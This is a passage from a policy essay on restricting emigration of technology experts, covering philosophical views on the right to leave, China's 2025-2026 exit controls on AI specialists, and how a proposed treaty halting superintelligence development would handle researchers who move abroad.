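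However, both men wanted to make private visits, so the judges did not have to decide whether Russia could stop Bartik from taking a job with a foreign missile programme. They mentioned, without ruling on it, that a few former Soviet states still restricted permanent emigration by people who had known secrets. A restraining government could argue that it wanted to keep skills at home. Skills are harder to send abroad than facts, since an engineer can email a design but not her ten years of laboratory experience. This argument is stronger for technologies that need physical experiments than for software, because a programmer can work for a foreign company without emigrating.

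### Leaving as the basis of a strict community

Some philosophers think the freedom to leave entitles a community to make heavy demands on its members. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American libertarian Robert Nozick imagined a society of many different communities. Because members had chosen to join and could go elsewhere, each community could impose rules that he thought no state may impose on everyone. He called a community an "association" if its members were free to leave and an "east-berlin" if they were not.

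Chandran Kukathas, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), would tolerate even communities that treat their members harshly, provided that the members may leave. He does not think that having much to lose by leaving makes someone unfree to go. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that girls in such communities often receive little education and marry young, so the members with the most reason to leave are the least able to. Children who grow up in a society without an important technology might face a milder version of this problem if they never learn the skills that employers elsewhere expect.

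Nozick and Kukathas hold that a community that closed its border to protect a ban would lose its right to impose it. Their defence of strict communities also depends on people having somewhere else to go. If every country banned a technology, nobody could escape the ban by emigrating, so its supporters would need a different justification, such as the danger the technology poses to other people.

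Nozick also asked why states let people avoid helping the poor by emigrating, if that help matters so much that no resident may opt out. He meant this as a criticism of compulsory welfare, but a society that wants restraint worldwide faces the same question, since it needs some way to reach people who have left.

Sharp (2023) argues in *The Right to Emigrate* that no single reason explains this right. Leaving protects people whose government threatens their basic rights, lets others pursue work and relationships abroad, and makes unequal political power easier to escape. Norwegians' basic rights are secure, yet most people would think it wrong for Norway to forbid them to leave. A society that restrains technology could not justify keeping its citizens in just by treating them well.

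### What skilled emigrants may owe

Gillian Brock and Michael Blake wrote *Debating Brain Drain* (2015) about doctors, nurses and other professionals who leave poor countries for rich ones. *Justice, Fairness, and the Brain Drain* (Blake and Brock 2016) gives the example of Malawi, which lost 75 nurses to Britain in 2002, about 12% of the nurses living in Malawi.

Brock (2016), in *Responsibilities In An Unjust World*, argues that a poor but legitimate state may ask students to sign a contract before their training begins, promising a short period of service, such as a year, or extra tax for a limited time. The state may do this only if it has invested in training, the graduates can relieve a severe shortage, and the losses from emigration exceed the benefits. Brock compares this service to jury duty, which liberal states already require. Graduates who broke the contract could still leave,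 but the state would pursue them for compensation, much as governments do for unpaid child support. Blake and Brock's summary of the book goes slightly further, describing Brock as accepting a temporary restriction on leaving in some circumstances.

Blake (2016), in *Ethics, Politics, and Emigration*, accepts that a state may tax what people earn but denies that it may make them do a particular job. In his view, a government that coerces someone must offer a justification that this person could accept, and other people's need for her work is not enough. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, only one woman is still fertile, and Blake would not force her to have a child even to prevent human extinction. He adds that even if forced labour were sometimes right, nobody should give states the power to decide when, because they would soon use it for convenience.

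Carens (2016), in *Expanding the Brain Drain Debate*, thinks Brock and Blake do not really disagree about whether states may restrict emigration. The practical difference between them is certainly small if Brock would let people leave in breach of contract.

Anna Stilz concludes in *Is There an Unqualified Right to Leave?* that a legitimate state may regulate emigration. According to Sharp, she grounds the right to leave in people's interest in developing their moral powers, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the capacities to act justly and to form one's own idea of a good life. Sharp also credits her with the point that leaving a country need not end a person's obligations to it. In a doctoral dissertation, Sam (2021) defends continuing to tax emigrants' worldwide income where unrestricted emigration has unjustly caused great losses.

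These arguments apply only partly to technological restraint, because Malawi wants its nurses to do the work it trained them for, while a society that restrains a technology wants its specialists to stop working on it. Brock's service contract would therefore help only with brain drain, for example by keeping doctors in a country whose income had fallen behind. Blake's objection to forced labour is also weaker here, since an engineer barred from working on one technology can choose any other job. But his demand that coercion be justified to the person coerced still applies if the government also refuses to let her leave.

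### When leaving could endanger everyone

Suppose a technology could kill people everywhere, including in the society that has renounced it. An expert who goes abroad to work on it puts her former neighbours at risk, and Article 12 lets a state restrict exit to protect the rights of others. This is the best argument for stopping people leaving, because it concerns people's lives and not just their income.

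In *Emigration in a Time of Cholera*, Oberman (2016) compares emergency limits on leaving to quarantine and sets out when they could be justified. There must be convincing evidence that the restriction is necessary to prevent severe harm and would be effective, and the restriction must be proportionate. If the state is holding skilled workers so that they will help others, the workers must also have a duty to help and a duty to stay to provide that help. Oberman doubts that restrictions meant to prevent brain drain meet these conditions today.

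The necessity requirement rules out most exit restrictions meant to prevent a drain of people. Oberman argues that the Berlin Wall was unnecessary even if East Germany could not have functioned without it, because the regime itself was unnecessary. By the same reasoning, a society that was losing too many people over a ban could repeal the ban instead of stopping people from leaving. A rich society could also pay people to stay. But repeal is not a reasonable alternative if it would lead to a catastrophe.

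A government can still forbid the dangerous work without forbidding people to leave. An engineer who moves abroad endangers nobody unless she chooses to do that work, whereas a traveller with cholera can infect others whatever she intends. Most people who leave will do something else, such as retire, join a spouse or visit a sick father. A law against the work does not restrict them, and it also covers people who help a foreign project from home.

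A travel ban could hold many harmless people for each dangerous one it stops. Suppose 1,000 experts want to leave each year and 20 of them would join a dangerous project. A general ban holds 980 people who would not have joined, or 49 for each one who would. If officials instead screen applicants, they might correctly identify 90% of the 20 and wrongly suspect 10% of the rest. They would then stop 18 people who would have joined and 98 who would not, so about 84% of those held would be harmless.

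Defenders of a travel ban can reply that a law against the work is hard to enforce abroad. The host country may refuse to hand the engineer over, and a trial after a catastrophe would come too late. They can point out that criminal courts already act before harm occurs, by punishing preparation for some crimes and taking the passports of people awaiting trial. If work on the technology abroad were a crime, signing a contract with a foreign laboratory might count as preparation, and a judge could order the engineer to stay. Forbidding the act would then lead to forbidding departure, as it did in Ireland's X case. But the order would rest on evidence about one person's plans, and everyone else could still travel.

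It is harder to show that such an order would make anyone safer. If a foreign project already employs 2,000 comparable engineers, keeping 20 more away reduces its potential staff by about 1% and might delay it very little. The size of a catastrophe cannot justify a measure that hardly changes its probability. The case for an order is much stronger when the person is one of only five in the world with a crucial skill, especially if the skill cannot be taught remotely. For such a person, a court order that expired after a year or two and could be appealed might pass the proportionality test.

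Blake's warning about emergency powers would apply even then. Russia kept its travel ban for decades after the censorship that gave it a purpose had ended, and still used it against people who wanted to visit their parents.

### Testing each kind of restriction

Incentives to stay do not conflict with Article 12. Their availability makes stricter measures harder to defend, because a government that has never tried paying its specialists to stay cannot easily claim that a travel ban was the least intrusive option.

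Whether an exit tax is a permissible limit on the right to leave depends on its design. Norway's would probably be permissible, because people can leave first and pay later. The Soviet diploma tax, which people had to pay before they left, resembles the excessive passport fees that the Human Rights Committee criticised. A government could defend a modest tax as compensation for brain drain, but not as a way to protect national security.

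A similar distinction applies to capital controls. Article 12 protects the movement of people, not money, so it doesn't cover a limit on buying foreign shares. A rule that left emigrants with too little to live on would be much harder to separate from a restriction on leaving.

Obligations that still apply to people abroad, such as Italy's law on surrogacy, barely restrict the right to leave, because people may go wherever they like. They are usually the best available alternative to a travel ban, so a government that wants a ban has to explain why an obligation would not be enough.

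A requirement to get permission before travelling fails if it covers everyone who has ever had certain knowledge, as Russia's did. To have a chance of passing, it would have to specify which knowledge is dangerous, allow private visits where possible, and make officials judge each person's actual plans and give reasons. It would also need an end date and an independent appeal. Even a careful system would be open to the objection in *Bartik* if experts could pass on the same knowledge from home. (The next section covers China's rules for AI specialists.)

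Closing the border to most people would almost certainly fail as a permanent policy, because it would make the freedom to leave an exception rather than the rule. Democracies have closed their borders in this way briefly. From March 2020 to November 2021, Australia forbade its citizens and permanent residents to leave without an exemption, mainly to stop them from bringing COVID-19 back. Travel spread the disease, and the government could expect to reopen the border once enough people had been vaccinated. A society that had permanently renounced a technology could not expect to reopen its border, and most of the people it kept in would never have worked on the technology.

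## China's exit controls on AI specialists, 2025 and 2026

China restricts travel by some AI specialists because its government wants to keep the technology and fears that engineers will take what they know to American competitors. A government practising worldwide restraint would want AI work to stop, but it would worry about the same few people leaving. China's restrictions are therefore a current example of exit controls on a small group of experts.

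Some of the controls are published law. Outsiders know about other controls, including the strictest, only from news reports that mostly rely on unnamed sources.

| In force or reported | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to AI leaders to avoid the United States | News reports |
| March 2026 | Ban on founders of the AI company Manus leaving China | News reports |
| April 2026 | Order that Meta undo its purchase of Manus | Official decision |
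| May 2026 | Travel approval for selected AI staff at private firms | News report, unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | Limits on sending technical staff abroad | Published regulation |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology export rules | Published regulation |
| Late September 2026 | Travel approval for some families | News report, unnamed sources |
| 16 October 2026 | Registration of certain technology exports | Published announcement |
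| 16 October 2026 | Longer list of controlled exports | Published draft |

### From advice to approval

In March 2025 the Chinese government reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* cites data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff as the reasons. The Wall Street Journal reported the advice that year and said it fell short of a ban. Some engineers at private firms also had to tell the authorities about trips abroad, but they usually didn't need permission.

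Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that selected people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before travelling abroad. Officials chose founders, researchers and executives for their importance to the country rather than just their rank or employer, according to the article, which The Straits Times published as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and heads of state-owned companies, but restricting employees of private firms was unusual. Bloomberg could not establish how many people needed approval.

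In late September Bloomberg reported that the requirement had spread to some families. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) says that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips. Officials had already told several people about the requirement and planned to extend it to more over time.

Bloomberg's sources said the aim was to stop know-how from reaching the United States. Restricting families' travel could help because an expert who goes to a conference abroad is more likely to return if his wife and children are still in China. East Germany had no such safeguard in the 1950s, when people with permits to visit the West could stay there. But the restrictions also burden relatives who may know nothing about AI.

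If the reports are accurate, China went from travel advice for AI specialists to exit controls on their relatives in about 18 months. This is one example of a narrow exit restriction growing quickly, under a government that already had experience restricting travel and faced no election over it.

### Manus

Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company reinvented itself as a Singapore business that summer and laid off staff in China. Meta bought the company in December for more than $2 billion.

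Chinese officials then investigated whether the sale had broken rules on technology exports. The Financial Times reported that they barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country during the investigation. In April 2026 officials ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

By then the deal had closed, investors had received their money and employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices. According to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, Meta cut the start-up off from its internal data in early June, while the founders explored raising about $1 billion towards buying the company back. On 11 August Manus announced its return to independence. It told users that some would lose data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

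China still had power over Manus after the company moved to Singapore. The reported travel ban suggests this was partly because officials could stop founders who were in China from leaving, wherever their company was based. Other founders might conclude that they should stay abroad once they have left, or wait to sell their companies until their families are abroad too.

### The rules of September 2026

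The regulation known as Order 841 is the clearest legal basis for barring technology specialists from leaving China. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Article 4, available in Chinese and English in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives officials three grounds for barring Chinese citizens from leaving.

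| Ground | Who decides | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A national ministry or provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking export-control or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another national authority | No limit stated |

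The third ground matters most for AI specialists, and it is the only one without a time limit. Even the Russian ban on Arkadiy Bartik had to end after five years. Officials must normally give a barred person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but they may keep the decision secret if telling the person could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since the third ground concerns security, that exception could cover many cases.

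Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out that officials can bar someone from leaving only if the person has broken a rule and may have endangered security. On their reading, working in AI or for a particular company is not enough on its own. They add that Order 841 does not create a completely new system of exit approvals.

*《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), by the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, reads the article more broadly, as a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of export rules. It cites the reported ban on Manus's chief executive as an earlier example. The wording of the third ground supports Song and Guan's narrower reading because it requires a violation. But the violation can be of rules on export controls, technology trade "or other regulations", so an official may have little difficulty finding one.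 The political scientist Chong Ja Ian, in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), expects outsiders to learn how far the powers reach only when officials use them.

The government says ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the country's internet regulator said the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activities. *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, carries a similar assurance from the immigration authority.

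This is probably true for most people. CNA's *‘No problem at all’* reports that China processed 369 million border crossings in the first half of 2026, 10.8% more than a year earlier. The count includes foreigners and predates Order 841, but it shows that mass travel can continue while selected specialists need approval. Some people still worried. A Beijing resident told the Globe and Mail, in an article reposted as *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), that he felt no panic until warnings about 15 September filled his social media. In East Germany, rumours that the border would close affected how many people fled, so even a narrow rule could cause departures if people expect a broader one.

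Order 841 is also separate from the approval system that Bloomberg described. A specialist can obey every export rule and still need permission for a holiday. It is unclear whether officials who refuse must give a reason or whether she can appeal. The lack of a required reason or a right of appeal would make the approval system much harder to defend under the proportionality test in the previous section, although China has signed but not ratified the Covenant that contains the test.

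### Controls on money and know-how

China has also tried to stop companies from moving AI technology abroad. Bloomberg reported that after the Manus sale, China moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms. This measure is narrower than the $50,000 personal quota on foreign currency, because it concerns who owns a company rather than where households keep their savings.

Rules on Chinese investment abroad, known as Order 837, followed on 1 July 2026. Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026) describes a system for supervising these investments throughout their life. The rules also restrict sending technical staff abroad, or training and advising people there, in connection with prohibited exports. Otherwise, a company could send engineers abroad to rebuild technology it was forbidden to export.

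On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents, chip design and computing clusters. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

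- training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- the model ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reported that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of the computation needed to reach it, and four models had passed the second threshold.

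Comments on the list were due by 15 November, and the ministries had not adopted it by 20 November, when Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described it as a proposal. However, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including when a foreign buyer takes control of the technology's Chinese owner. ChinaTalk argues that this effectively writes the Manus case into the rules, so that moving a company's legal home abroad would no longer help it escape Chinese jurisdiction.

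The commerce ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Some advocates of restraint use similar language. But the controls would apply only to exports, so Chinese companies could keep developing and using the same systems at home.

The draft does not cover technology that is already public, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights (the parameter values needed to run them). A foreign laboratory can therefore download a leading Chinese model, even though an engineer who helped train it may need permission to visit that laboratory.

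The exit controls make sense if the government mainly wants to protect what companies do not publish, such as training data, code and the experience of their staff. The objection in *Bartik*, that experts can pass on secrets without leaving the country, applies to data and code but less to experience.

A longer export list would also give officials more reasons to ban people from leaving, since Order 841 makes breaking export rules a ground for a ban. Song and Guan already advise companies to ask whether a conversation abroad, or remote access to a computer, could count as a transfer of controlled technology. A cautious employer might cancel trips that officials would have allowed.

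### Do exit controls make engineers leave earlier?

Bloomberg predicted that travel approvals could make engineers with global ambitions choose earlier in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* adds that engineers may leave before officials put them on the list, and that Chinese specialists abroad may be less willing to return. Neither article gives figures for departures, returns or recruitment, so these predictions remain untested.

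A hypothetical example shows that the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose a 25-year-old engineer will find out within three years whether foreign laboratories want to hire her, and the chance that they do is 50%. If they do, a career abroad is worth $1 million more to her than staying. If they don't, moving abroad leaves her $300,000 worse off.

If the border is open, she should wait, because she then moves only if foreign laboratories want her. Waiting is worth $500,000 on average, while leaving now is worth $350,000 (half of $1 million minus half of $300,000). A 30% chance that officials will stop her once she has proved herself reduces the value of waiting to $350,000 as well. If the chance is any higher, she should leave now. The most promising engineers are also the most likely to be put on the list, so they have the strongest reason to leave early.

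If engineers left China early in their careers, the controls might still reduce the immediate transfer of know-how, because an engineer who leaves at 25 knows few of her country's secrets. But brain drain would increase, because China would lose most of her working life, and she might later do her best work for a competitor.

The number of people who respond this way depends on how likely they think they are to be listed and refused permission to travel. An engineer may doubt that she will ever be important enough to list, or expect officials to approve her trips. She may also avoid the work that gets people listed. That choice would hurt China, but a government trying to restrain the technology would welcome talented people choosing another field.

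Exit controls could be more damaging to a society that is restraining a technology when they discourage people from returning. A government that wants the technology stopped everywhere should want its citizens to quit foreign laboratories and come home, but they are less likely to do so if they may not be able to leave again.

It will take time to find out what happened in China. Publication records showed how few American stem-cell scientists moved abroad after 2001, but such records only show a move once someone publishes from a new address. Researchers will also have to separate the effect of travel approvals from the effects of changes in American visa policy and in salaries. Chinese companies made rapid progress on AI models in the summer of 2026, but the controls were only months old by then, so this is little evidence of their effect.

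### How open societies could keep AI researchers

In *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* (Australian Institute of International Affairs), Alexander Yen, a doctoral student in international relations at Oxford, argues against copying China. He thinks Australia, Britain and the United States became scientific centres partly because talented people could come, work and leave. He suggests more public money for research, few bureaucratic obstacles to movement, and perhaps a shared visa for specialists to move between the three countries.

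Yen also wants institutions to consider the risk that someone will leave before giving them access to elite mentors, advanced models or large amounts of computing power. When the public pays for training, he would allow repayment clauses, waiting periods before certain jobs, and a duty to report later jobs. These are mild exit restrictions, similar to Brock's contracts for doctors, but people would know about them before accepting the training.

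An employer trying to judge who might leave could easily slip into discriminating by nationality or ethnicity, which Yen rejects. Yen gives the example of Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher who left the University of California, Los Angeles for Beijing in 2020. China offered him a generously funded institute, while in America his ideas were marginal and his background had made people suspicious of him.

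Democracies can also restrict access to a technology instead of stopping people from leaving. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, a restriction that was later lifted. The restriction did not require anyone to get permission to travel, but such a rule treats foreign researchers as a risk because of their nationality.

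Paying specialists enough to stay is a bigger difficulty. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta has offered some AI experts bonuses of $100 million. Matching that for 100 people would cost $10 billion, more than ten times the $868 million spent over two decades keeping former Soviet weapons scientists in civilian projects. But few researchers receive such offers, and many would stay for less because they value their colleagues, family or way of life.

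A restraining society would have less to offer AI researchers than the countries Yen has in mind. Those countries can attract researchers with better laboratories and more computing power, but a restraining society could not do so without abandoning its ban. It would have to offer them good work in another field, which may satisfy someone who enjoys difficult problems but not someone who wants to build advanced AI.

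## How a halt to AI development would deal with people who leave

China restricts travel by AI specialists to retain the technology, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organisation where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants governments to stop it everywhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, by which they mean AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. The draft is still a useful test case because it aims at worldwide restraint, which fails if researchers can leave and finish the work elsewhere.

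### What the draft would forbid

The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft export list. Anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and have to accept monitoring, while smaller projects would need neither. Companies could keep running models like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but could not train new ones on that scale.

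Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries in the agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside it.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Scher and colleagues consider the ban necessary because better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, so limits on chips alone would gradually stop working.

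How much emigration matters depends on which countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Closing the American border would not add much time, because that company already has its researchers. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. The draft therefore starts with the United States and China and aims to include nearly every country. An engineer who moved from one member country to another would face the same ban, so only moves to non-members would threaten the agreement.

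### What the draft requires and what MIRI adds

MIRI discussed such moves in a blog post of 25 November 2025, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence). MIRI argues that talent flight makes the other threats worse, because few people can advance the most capable AI and even a handful could greatly help a programme outside the agreement. MIRI worries about both drain and transfer. The worry about drain is weaker, since member countries would have banned much of the work these people do best.

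MIRI proposes several responses, but only some of them are obligations in the draft itself.

| Measure | Where it appears | Status if governments adopted the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on prohibited research within a member's jurisdiction | Article VIII | Required |
| Ban on funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise assisting such research | Article VIII | Required of governments |
| Penalties for domestic researchers who break the ban | Article IX | Required |
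| Checks on where former researchers work | Article IX | Optional |
| Asylum and safe travel for whistleblowers | Article X | Required |
| Paid work in safer fields | Commentary and post | Suggestion |
| Arrest of researchers who move to non-members | Post | Suggestion |
| Discouraging travel to "rogue states" | Post | Suggestion |

MIRI says the duty not to assist will "travel with people and organizations" and apply to research anywhere. The duty would then follow the person, like Italy's surrogacy law. But Article VIII places the duty on governments and requires them to stop prohibited research only within their own jurisdiction. A government could read this as including its citizens abroad, or it could limit the ban to its own territory and still claim to comply. Article IX mentions penalties only for "domestic" researchers. If the drafters want the duty to reach emigrants, they will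 have to write that into the treaty or persuade each member to pass a law like Italy's.

Neither article provides for extradition. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members would not have to enforce the ban against non-members, only to help with reasonable measures or at least not obstruct them. The main threat to an emigrant is therefore arrest on a later trip to a member country. That would be a strong deterrent if nearly every country had joined, because even someone who had been free to leave might never be able to visit her parents or change planes in Frankfurt without risking prison.

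In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Some countries prosecute such crimes wherever they happen, so their courts could still try an emigrant who had given up their original citizenship. The International Criminal Court would be less useful because neither the United States nor China is a member.

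The draft encourages some people to travel. Members must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and may not punish them by restricting their movement. Scher and colleagues cite a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The same approach could draw researchers out of a forbidden project in a non-member country, weakening it without closing any borders. The draft also lists visa bans among the measures members may take against a country that is building superintelligence. Members would need to exempt that country's researchers from the bans, or they might trap the people they most want to leave.

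Article XV, on withdrawal, leaves a larger gap. A country that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. The article does not mention the country's researchers. After the withdrawal, they would still live there, and their government would no longer have to forbid their work.

### An American rule that follows people abroad

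The United States already has a rule like the one MIRI has in mind. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. The rule covers servicing a machine or arranging a delivery, even if none of the equipment is American. The United States adopted it to slow a rival, not to renounce chips, but it shows how people respond when a government regulates their work abroad and leaves them free to travel.

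Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The American suppliers KLA and Lam Research withdrew employees from the Chinese memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory. Chinese firms faced a harder problem because some of their leaders were American. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

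Those executives could apply for a licence, change their duties, resign, or give up American citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule began, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. Social media posts exaggerated in claiming that every American in the Chinese chip industry had resigned at once. These individual cases don't show how many people made each choice. In 2023 the government exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects those who work for Chinese firms.

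The rule took effect quickly because large companies enforced it on their own staff. ASML and KLA could not risk losing access to American technology or customers. A laboratory in a country under sanctions would have much less to lose, so compliance would depend on the individual. Someone who had decided to live there for good might give up her citizenship, as Yin did, and pay any exit tax out of her new salary. It is also hard to say how much the rule on people slowed Chinese chipmaking, because the United States restricted exports of equipment at the same time.

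### What the loss of 1% of researchers would mean

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to the most advanced AI. One per cent of them could be from a handful of people to a whole laboratory. The group sizes below come from Scher and colleagues, except for 20,000, a round figure standing in for "tens of thousands".

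| Group | Size | 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People whom the head of one Amazon laboratory would trust to lead the building of a top model | under 150 | 1 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | about 5,000 | 50 |
| Researchers who matter to the most advanced AI | 20,000 | 200 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | about 70,000 | 700 |

The paper on DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, lists 199 authors. If 200 of 20,000 researchers moved to the same non-member country, they would form a group of about the same size. They might not be as good a team, but they would probably be better suited to the work than a random 1%, which would include many specialists in the wrong subjects. Those most determined to continue would go first, and a foreign government would try to hire the best of them.

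Most researchers would probably stop the work. People generally obey criminal laws, and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher informally estimates that a ban would reduce total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. American stem-cell scientists responded similarly after 2001, mostly staying and doing less of the restricted work.

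The more people at home comply with a halt, the larger the emigrants' share of the remaining research. Suppose that 1% of researchers emigrate and keep working as hard as before. If secret work at home amounts to 10% of the effort before the halt, the emigrants raise the total by a tenth, but if it amounts to only 1%, they double it.

A government could reduce the number of researchers who leave by paying them to stay. MIRI suggests funding jobs in safer research, which would also force foreign programmes to offer more, and Scher and colleagues cite the payments to Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent. If most rich countries joined the agreement, many of the high outside offers AI researchers now receive would disappear. Researchers might then face a choice like the one Soviet scientists had, between a funded job at home and an illegal one in a country like North Korea.

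### Can chip controls make emigration harmless?

MIRI argues that many of the dangers from non-members are "moot if they simply don't have the chips". American companies design most AI chips, one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the machines it uses to print the finest circuits come only from ASML. A country cut off from this supply would struggle to replace chips as they wore out. Even if very good researchers moved there, it could not train a large model in a reasonable time.

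The time needed to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations supports this argument as long as the country has very few chips.

| H100s or equivalent | Days to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | 731 |
| 100 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 |

With 16 chips, a group of emigrants would need two years for a single training run of 10²⁴ operations. A country that had kept 1,000 chips, worth roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, could complete one every two weeks. Keeping chips out of a country is also difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. But a run of that size would not by itself produce superintelligence, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations and is not superintelligent.

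Emigrants could also invent methods that need fewer chips, and they may not need many chips to do that. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Developers found about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s cost about $250,000, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, and testing them at large scale takes far more chips.

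As a rough calculation, suppose a country has only 16 H100s and wants to train in a month a model that would take it two years today. Its researchers must cut the computing needed by a factor of about 24. At the old rate of a threefold improvement each year, this would take about 3 years. Suppose also that the rate of progress is proportional to the research effort that remains. The last column uses a much faster rate, taken from the title of a December 2025 post on MIRI's blog, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

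| Effort as a share of its level before the halt | Years needed at 3× a year | Years needed at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no halt) | 3 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 29 | 8 |
| 10%, plus emigrants equal to 1% | 26 | 7 |
| 1% | 291 | 78 |
| 1%, plus emigrants equal to 1% | 145 | 39 |

In every row, the halt itself changes the date much more than the emigrants do. The emigrants bring it forward by three years or less if 10% of the effort continues anyway. If only 1% continues, they halve the wait, but it is still decades long. Emigration on this scale is therefore a slow danger as long as the chip controls work.

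The calculation could be too reassuring, because a small group may achieve more per person than a large field in which many people repeat each other's work. A single discovery can also replace years of steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. The calculation might also be too pessimistic, because the old rate of progress came from companies that could test their ideas on thousands of chips.

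Scher thinks that a halt needs both chip controls and limits on research. If he is right, chip controls cannot make emigration harmless, though they can give the other members years to notice a foreign project and respond. Chip controls also weaken the case for stopping researchers from leaving. The draft lets anyone own up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so a researcher who wants to break the ban can run small experiments at home and email the results. A travel ban would not stop her, just as it would not have stopped Bartik from revealing rocket secrets.

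### Monitoring people at home

Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, and none of them is a travel ban. Some concern chips and computer code, while others involve watching people, mainly at organisations or among researchers with the relevant skills. Inspectors could interview them, install monitoring software on their work devices, or make them work in secure rooms without phones. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring and payments. Police could pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch people willing to join.

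Fake job offers might discourage emigration without restricting it. An engineer who received a generous offer from abroad could not be sure it was real, and might report it to protect herself. But she might also refuse genuine foreign jobs in permitted fields, or feel that her government regarded her as a suspect.

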